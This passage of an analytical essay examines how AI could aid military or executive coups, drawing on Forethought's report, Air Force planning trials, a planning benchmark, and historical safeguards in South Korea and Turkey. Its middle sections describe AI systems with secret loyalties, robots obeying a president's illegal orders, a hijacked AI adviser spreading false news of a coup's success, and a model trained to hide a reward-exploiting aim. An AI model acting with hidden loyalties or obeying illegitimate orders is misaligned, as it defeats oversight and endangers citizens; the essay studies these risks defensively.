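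Better secrecy would add to both gains. If AI also replaced ten of the faction's planners and two of the commander's, without creating any new risk of exposure, the faction's chance would rise to about 23 per cent and the commander's to about 63. A sound plan can win over officers who like the aim but doubt the method, as it apparently did at the cavalry school in Santarém. If the better plan also raised the faction's *c* from 0.4 to 0.5, its chance would be 24 per cent even without better secrecy.

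The faction's advantage is more robust when measured in proportion. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the faction's chance by 1.9 whatever the other two terms are, while it multiplies the commander's by 1.06. But a government estimating how many coups to expect should consider the gain in percentage points and whether plotters would act at such odds at all, which depends on the thresholds discussed in the previous section.

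### What if AI replaced the people who have to obey?

In their Forethought report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar mainly discuss a different way AI could help a coup. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power. They say these systems would have to be far more advanced than those of April 2025. The fields include strategic planning, weapons development, persuasion, cyber attack, public administration and the control of military systems. A group with exclusive access to such abilities would have a large advantage over everyone else.

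Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse, delay or leak the plan. The Forethought report's larger claim is that a leader could replace them with singularly loyal AI, meaning systems built to obey one person or a small group ahead of the law or the institution. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

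This would raise the compliance term, where the commander in the table has most to gain. In the earlier example of a chain of command with four unreliable links, an order to use force arrived intact only 24 per cent of the time. If AI systems replaced all four links and each passed the order on 99 per cent of the time, that figure would rise to 96 per cent. The leader wouldn't need a better plan for entering the building, because he would no longer depend on people who might hesitate to carry out the order.

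Davidson says in the AXRP interview that AI makes executive coups "a fair bit more plausible", for two reasons. A leader who controlled the best AI and denied it to his opponents would have an advantage in the long contest with courts and legislatures, and loyal AI would free him from depending on supporters who have limits on what they will do. Davidson thinks loyal military AI could be enough by itself, since a president with an obedient robot army would not need a brilliant strategy. He finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to AI would be enough without loyal systems. He thinks such access would mainly be useful for advice on getting loyal systems into the army.

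He also argues that a minority of loyal systems could be enough. If a tenth of the military's AI obeyed the plotters and the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth would face no opposition. This is the same coordination problem, except that designers would have decided in advance how most of the army would behave.

#### Could a faction use loyal AI as well?

Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while following someone else's instructions. If military AI were secretly loyal to a person outside the chain of command, it could obey that person even though they had no authority over it. In the table's terms, a faction with both a better plan and compliance of 0.95 would succeed 45 per cent of the time, more than four times its starting chance.

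Few factions could arrange this. The report describes the leaders of AI companies as the greatest risk because they control how the systems are made, which a group of majors does not. Davidson adds that a company might fear discovery years later, if somebody kept a copy of the model and tested it with a new method. A president who openly demands loyalty to his office has no such secret to protect. Davidson also doubts that one AI system will directly control every drone and robot, so a plotter might have to influence hundreds of specialised systems while military contractors checked the designs.

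Forethought's example of a conventional military coup is more favourable to a faction. Most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few high-ranking officers with access to advanced cyber tools take control of the adviser. They then use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, this message could be very powerful, because it would change what each officer expected the others to do. But the officers would have to believe the adviser over everything else they heard. Major Remer, for example, obeyed the German conspirators' orders until he heard Hitler's voice on the telephone.

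#### What critics and allies have replied

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that they couldn't install it on military robots that the government controls, and that an AI adviser outside a ministry has no legal power to act for the ministry. Filan suggested that individual admirals might make their own robots loyal to themselves. If several did so, the president would again have to win over a group of commanders. Davidson thought the people who buy and set up the software would be better placed to do this than admirals, but agreed it was possible.

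Filan also argued that a company that gave an AI system a secret loyalty would have shown that a system can hide its aims, so its leaders ought to worry that the system was hiding aims of its own. Davidson was not convinced that this would stop them, because they might trust their internal tests and might have been ready to deploy the system anyway. But he accepted that a worried company would be slower to push its AI into the armed forces, which would make a coup harder.

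The Effective Altruism Forum post agrees with Forethought that exclusive access is dangerous, but argues that the more immediate risk is a few private companies deciding who gets the most capable models. Anthropic restricted Mythos but gave selected companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. The post calls this sensible but objects to a private company choosing whom to protect. If access remains this narrow, advanced AI planning will benefit people whom governments and AI companies already trust, and most factions will have to use models sold to the public.

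Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries for people working at human speed will automatically work for AI. The Assembly took two and a half hours to stop Yoon, which might have been too slow if his orders had gone to machines. But its vote worked because soldiers and officials recognised it as a reason to stop, and designers could in principle make an AI system respond the same way.

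I think Forethought's own scenarios show a difficulty that the replies don't resolve. A leader who wants loyal military AI needs engineers to build it, officials to buy it and often judges or legislators to permit it. He still needs consent, but he needs it years before the coup and for something that may look lawful, which probably favours him. In South Korea, people were much readier to carry out an order that looked ordinary than one to drag lawmakers out of a chamber, and signing a procurement contract looks routine.

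Forethought said in 2025 that AI was still too limited to help significantly with a coup, and that military systems were not autonomous or common enough for someone to seize power by hacking them. As long as military units are made up of people, AI can improve a commander's plan without making his troops more obedient.

### How good is AI at planning now?

In September 2025, the US Air Force compared AI and human planners in an experiment called DASH 3. Teams from six companies and one from the Air Force worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on courses of action, the military's term for outline options for dealing with a problem. The tasks included moving aircraft to other bases and protecting a disabled ship. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force says that the AI tools produced options in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's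 options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

The human figure partly reflects how the experiment was set up. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure and about 20 pages of briefing material to remember. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, meanwhile, had carefully converted the briefing into a form that its software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that people can carry out.

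Speed alone is weak evidence of quality. In an earlier trial, DASH 2, AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the AI options would not have worked.

MA-Bench tests a longer, messier task. Each of its ten crises comes with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. The model has to write a brief of up to 3,000 words explaining the problem before anyone proposes a solution. A separate AI model then grades the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. For example, a good brief on protecting Cuban civilians has to keep that operation separate from planning for regime change, which the president has not yet approved.

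The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. About 60 per cent of the failures were simple omissions. The models met 72 per cent of the requirements for listing the limits on an operation, but only 31 per cent of those for saying what information the commander would still need, and 38 per cent of those for identifying the decisions he would face and where to watch for signs of them. Their briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, about two of them critical.

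These scores suggest that a plotter who knew little about planning could receive a fluent document with important things missing, and might not notice. An experienced staff officer would be more likely to see the gaps. On present evidence, AI may therefore help trained planners more than the untrained ones who need it most, which weakens the case that it would help factions more. The scores don't show whether AI is better or worse than a human staff, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison. The experts who checked the grading also agreed with one another only moderately.

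Neither test measures clandestine planning. The Air Force and the benchmark supplied the documents, the purpose was lawful, and nobody risked arrest by asking a question. In both, units could also be expected to follow a valid order. A plotter has to judge whom he can ask, what he can write down and which colonel will change sides, and a model could score 100 per cent on either test without being good at any of this.

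Other tests don't measure coup planning any more closely. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that most benchmarks for AI agents use tasks with checkable results, such as fixing a software bug. An agent's ability to work on such a task for many hours is weak evidence that it can predict a general's loyalty. Davidson expects strategic planning to improve later than coding and mathematics because developers can check a program or a proof automatically but have to wait to see how a political plan turns out. Coups would also make poor training material because they are few and no dataset records how good the plans were.

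## Which safeguards fit each kind of coup?

A safeguard that stops a coup by commanders may do little against one by a faction, because the two depend on different things. An army chief needs his orders to look lawful, and the law can make that harder by limiting what anybody may order in an emergency. A faction breaks the law with its first move, so a government has to counter it by other means, such as giving junior officers less reason to rebel or giving other armed units a reason to fight those who do.

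### Who may activate an emergency plan?

Restricting who can activate a plan helped somewhat in Berlin in 1944, because only Hitler and Fromm had that right and Fromm refused. It helped little in Athens in 1967, where the colonels arrested the man whose name they needed to activate the plan. A state can make such an arrest less useful to plotters by requiring a second official, in a different place, to confirm the order.

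The plan must also work when some of the leaders are dead or out of reach, and requiring confirmation makes that harder. Suppose plotters have a 30 per cent chance of capturing or winning over any one official, and each official has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable in a real emergency. Both figures are invented, and the table treats each official's outcome as independent of the others'.

| Who must agree | Chance that plotters can activate the plan | Chance that the state can activate it when needed |
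|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 95% |
| Two named officials | 9% | 90% |
| Any two of three officials | 22% | 99% |

If all three officials work in the same headquarters, one company of soldiers can capture them together and the protection largely disappears. Extra military signatures are also useless against service chiefs who have already agreed among themselves, as they had in Argentina in 1976 and Turkey in 1980. So at least one of the officials who confirm the order has to come from outside the armed forces. Even that fails if the outsider is a president who wants the coup, which is why many constitutions also give parliament a say.

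### What South Korea changed

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. The Assembly used this power in December 2024, so parliamentary control has worked at least once. But the rule also gives a president who wants to keep martial law a strong reason to stop lawmakers from voting.

On 3 July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to protect its vote on lifting martial law. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025), which dates the promulgation to 22 July. The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop*, named after the lawmaker who proposed the bill, lists other changes. Nobody may restrict access for lawmakers or their staff, or interfere with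 their meetings. Detained lawmakers have a right to attend a session on lifting martial law. The government must send the Assembly the minutes of the Cabinet meeting, which would make it harder for a president to pass off a formality as a discussion.

These rules make it easier for subordinates to judge whether an order is lawful. A captain can tell whether he is about to enter the Assembly and whether the Speaker has agreed, even though he may not be able to tell whether the country faces an emergency comparable to war. A president who is ready to break the constitution will probably break this law too, so its main effect would be on the officers who have to carry out his orders. That effect is untested, because no president has declared martial law since the law took effect.

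Six parties proposed a constitutional amendment that would have gone further, ending martial law at once if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours (Kim and Shim, 2026, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). At present, lawmakers have to meet to end martial law, so a president can prolong it by keeping them from meeting. Under the amendment, keeping them from meeting would also block the approval he needed. Forty-eight hours is still a long time, given that the Greek colonels had a new government sworn in within a day. The amendment needed 191 votes in an assembly of 286. It failed for lack of a quorum in May 2026, when the People Power Party, Yoon's former party, boycotted the vote.

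#### A right to refuse orders

South Korea has found it harder to agree on how soldiers should respond to an unlawful order. Article 25 of the law on military service requires them to obey their superiors' official orders. In September 2025 the defence minister and nine other lawmakers proposed requiring soldiers to follow only "legitimate orders" and letting them refuse any that were "clearly unlawful", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. The Asia Business Daily reports that a committee on military reform also recommended clear criteria for recognising such orders and immunity from prosecution for insubordination.

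Opposition lawmakers objected that soldiers could abuse the right and disrupt the chain of command. In February 2026 the ministry proposed milder wording that would let soldiers object when they disagreed about an order's legality. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* reports that by June the ministry was considering a two-step procedure. A soldier would first object, so that somebody could assess the order, and could then refuse it in certain cases. Parliament has so far passed a more modest measure, which requires teaching soldiers about the constitution and related laws to help them recognise an unlawful order, according to Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다* (2026).

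I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* calls the officers who resisted in December 2024 "the hidden heroes of that night". They had no statutory right to refuse. Such a right would probably matter most to officers who have doubts but fear a court martial. It would help less with orders that look harmless, such as the one to guard the election commission's servers, because only the more shocking orders are likely to count as "clearly unlawful".

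An objection can also help by delaying an order. If officers at four links in the chain each spent half an hour checking an order, it would reach the soldiers two hours late. That is most of the time the Assembly needed to end martial law, which was about two and a half hours. The same checks would delay a lawful order to protect a power station, so the opposition's worry has some basis.

### What Turkey withdrew in 2010

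Turkey abolished a protocol that let the army act inside the country on its own initiative. The general staff and the interior ministry had signed the protocol, known as EMASYA, in July 1997, soon after military pressure brought down Necmettin Erbakan's government. According to a description by the Turkish research foundation TESEV, reprinted in Bianet's *EMASYA Protocol Abrogated*, soldiers could intervene in civil disturbances without a civilian superior's permission when they thought it necessary. During an operation, the senior army commander in the area also took charge of police special units and the gendarmerie, a rural police force. Joint centres in the provincial garrisons gave the army access to intelligence gathered by civilian bodies.

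Such an arrangement would save a plotting commander a good deal of work, because it put some of the police under him before any coup began and gave his staff an ordinary reason to plan operations in Turkish cities. Taşpınar (2010), in *Turkey's Difficult Democratization*, thought its purpose was in many ways to give a military intervention a legal framework and justification.

The interior minister announced the withdrawal on 4 February 2010. From then on, the army was to intervene only when a provincial governor asked it to. Governors are civilian officials, so a commander would need consent from outside the army before sending troops into the streets.

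The chief of the general staff, İlker Başbuğ, gave up the protocol with little resistance. "There is no need for it," he told a newspaper, because the law already gave the military the authority it needed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Government finally does away with covert military protocol*. He may have meant only the governors' power to call in troops. But The National's *Turkish army surrenders right to rule the street* notes that laws tasking the armed forces with defending the republic against "inner threats" remained in force. One was Article 35 of the armed forces' internal service law, which the generals had cited in 1980 and parliament did not rewrite until 2013.

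The coup attempt of July 2016 did not fairly test the reform, because the plotters acted outside the chain of command. Withdrawing a protocol does not stop an officer from lying about why his men are on a bridge. The reform may also not have lasted. Turkish Review later reported that the Justice and Development Party, whose government had withdrawn the protocol, was reinstating it.

### Spending, reform and junior officers

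Legal controls of this kind do little to stop captains and majors who never intended to seek approval from a governor or parliament. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) looked for measures that do work against such officers. They compiled data over time on who led coups in the Middle East and North Africa, what governments spent and what officers earned. They compared elite officers, who belong to the regime's political leadership, with junior and mid-ranking officers, whom they call combat officers.

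| Measure | Coups by elite officers | Coups by combat officers |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing with rival armed forces | Less likely | Little effect |
| A larger share of spending on defence | Less likely | Little effect |
| More social spending | No comparable effect reported | Less likely |
| Political liberalisation | More likely | Less likely |

King's College London's *Dr Eibl Publishes New Article Exploring Coups D'État* (2018) says that combat officers "remain unimpressed" by the conventional measures. One possible reason is that a rival force takes some authority away from a chief of staff, whereas a major has little to lose. Liberalisation might divide junior and senior officers because it gives discontented junior officers other ways to seek change while threatening their superiors' privileges.

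The study covers one region and compares governments that chose their own policies, so the spending may partly reflect other differences between them. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* is also more pessimistic. In its data on the same region from 1950 to 2013, coups became rarer, but a ruler's risk of falling to one at some point during his time in office stayed constant, even where he had taken precautions.

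The two findings are compatible if rulers who take precautions stay in office longer. A ruler who faces a 5 per cent risk each year has about a 40 per cent chance of falling within ten years. If precautions halve the annual risk and the ruler stays twice as long, the overall chance of falling is still about 40 per cent.

### What happens when rulers divide their forces?

Erica De Bruin has tested counterbalancing more widely, with data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), a summary of her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, reports that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, a study of sixteen coup attempts, De Bruin (2018) concluded that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. This matters for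 the design of other safeguards. Members of a presidential guard, for example, have a reason to resist because they can expect the new rulers to disband it.

The main drawback of creating a rival force is that regular officers resent losing money and status to it. In De Bruin's data, the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates such a force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* adds that the increase comes from new popular militias and intelligence services. New presidential guards and militarised police forces show no significant effect, although Ghana's presidential guard in the 1960s is one of De Bruin's examples of a counterweight that backfired.

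Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed. A new militia cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but raises the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent. The annual risk of a successful coup falls only from 2 to 1.8 per cent, while the risk of a failed one more than doubles, from 2 to 4.2 per cent.

Failed coups can be very destructive when both sides are armed. De Bruin finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup more likely to escalate into civil war. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which escalated.

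It is less clear that the militia causes the extra attempts. Rulers who already expect a coup may be more likely to create militias, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule this out. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, a global study of the years 1961 to 2000, finds that counterbalancing deters attempts. De Bruin's book also leaves out self-coups and countries with well-established norms against coups, so it offers little guidance on a case like South Korea's.

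### What AI developers and governments could do

Forethought recommends rules for AI that resemble several of these older safeguards. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Orders to military AI would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and a judge might be able to veto the orders. No single person could direct enough military AI to seize power, and armed forces would buy their systems from more than one developer.

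Buying from several suppliers is a form of counterbalancing, and it may bring some of the same problems. A general might resent losing sole control of his drones, and two fleets controlled by different people could fight each other.

AI systems refusing to help may not be enough to stop a coup. De Bruin's counterweights defeat coups mostly because somebody resists, and Davidson points out that a small minority of military AI loyal to the plotters could win if all the rest stood aside. Forethought partly addresses this by proposing that AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Humans would then decide whether to resist, which seems wiser than letting armed machines decide which side is legitimate.

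Audits are meant to find secret loyalties. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later checks could reveal tampering. One experiment offers some support for giving auditors this much access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. But the hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, and a loyalty its makers had tried hard to conceal could be much harder to detect.

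#### The developers' published rules

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits only a few things. One is helping any person or group to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic gives much the same reason as Forethought, that AI could replace the people whose cooperation such seizures have always needed. It wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

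In the December 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says it will not allow them to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It also lists persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that its models should never facilitate. These broader principles cover much of what a new dictatorship might do, but they describe the seizure of power less directly than Anthropic's prohibition does.

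### Why is an order that looks lawful harder to refuse?

If a captain asks an AI system how to overthrow the president, the question itself contains nearly all the information needed to judge the request. Novelists, historians and others may ask the same question innocently, but the system can usually discuss the subject without supplying an operational plan.

A staff officer who asks for a timetable for guarding public buildings under martial law might be doing his job. Refusing all such requests would make the system useless to a lawful government in an emergency, but it would be hard to pick out the few that come from plotters. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from a plotter, and that a filter flags 90 per cent of the plotters' requests and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged requests would come from plotters. The figures are invented, but the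 same problem will arise wherever coups are rare and emergency planning is routine.

The system may also be unable to determine who holds lawful authority. In August 1991, a Soviet officer could have shown such a system a signed decree naming Yanayev as acting president. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has worked out how AI should interpret the law when the parties make contradictory claims. It suggests recording how AI is used, along with each user's role and duties, and reviewing the records later for suspicious patterns. This could expose a plot that takes months to prepare, but would probably be too slow for one that takes a weekend. It also depends on reviewers who don't answer to the plotters.

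Anthropic reserves its absolute prohibition for flagrant cases and asks Claude to use judgement in the rest. It suggests Claude consider whether somebody is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Yoon's declaration would have looked fairly good on openness, since he made it on live television, but much worse on accountability once his command banned the Assembly's activities. An officer who asked Claude only for a route from a barracks to central Seoul, however, might have revealed none of this.

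South Korea's new law could make that judgement easier for AI systems as well as soldiers. A system given the rule could refuse to plan any entry into the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, without having to decide whether the emergency was real. It would still need a reliable way to check that approval, because a plotter could falsely claim to have it.

Developers can test such rules with staged requests, and Forethought wants several independent groups to do this across a wide range of scenarios, but no real coup is publicly known to have tested them. Published rules also may not cover every military system, since Anthropic notes that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution. Forethought therefore also wants governments and developers to write protections into procurement contracts. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed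 safeguards while seizing power, but a leader acting alone could not remove contract terms that the supplier enforces through the software.
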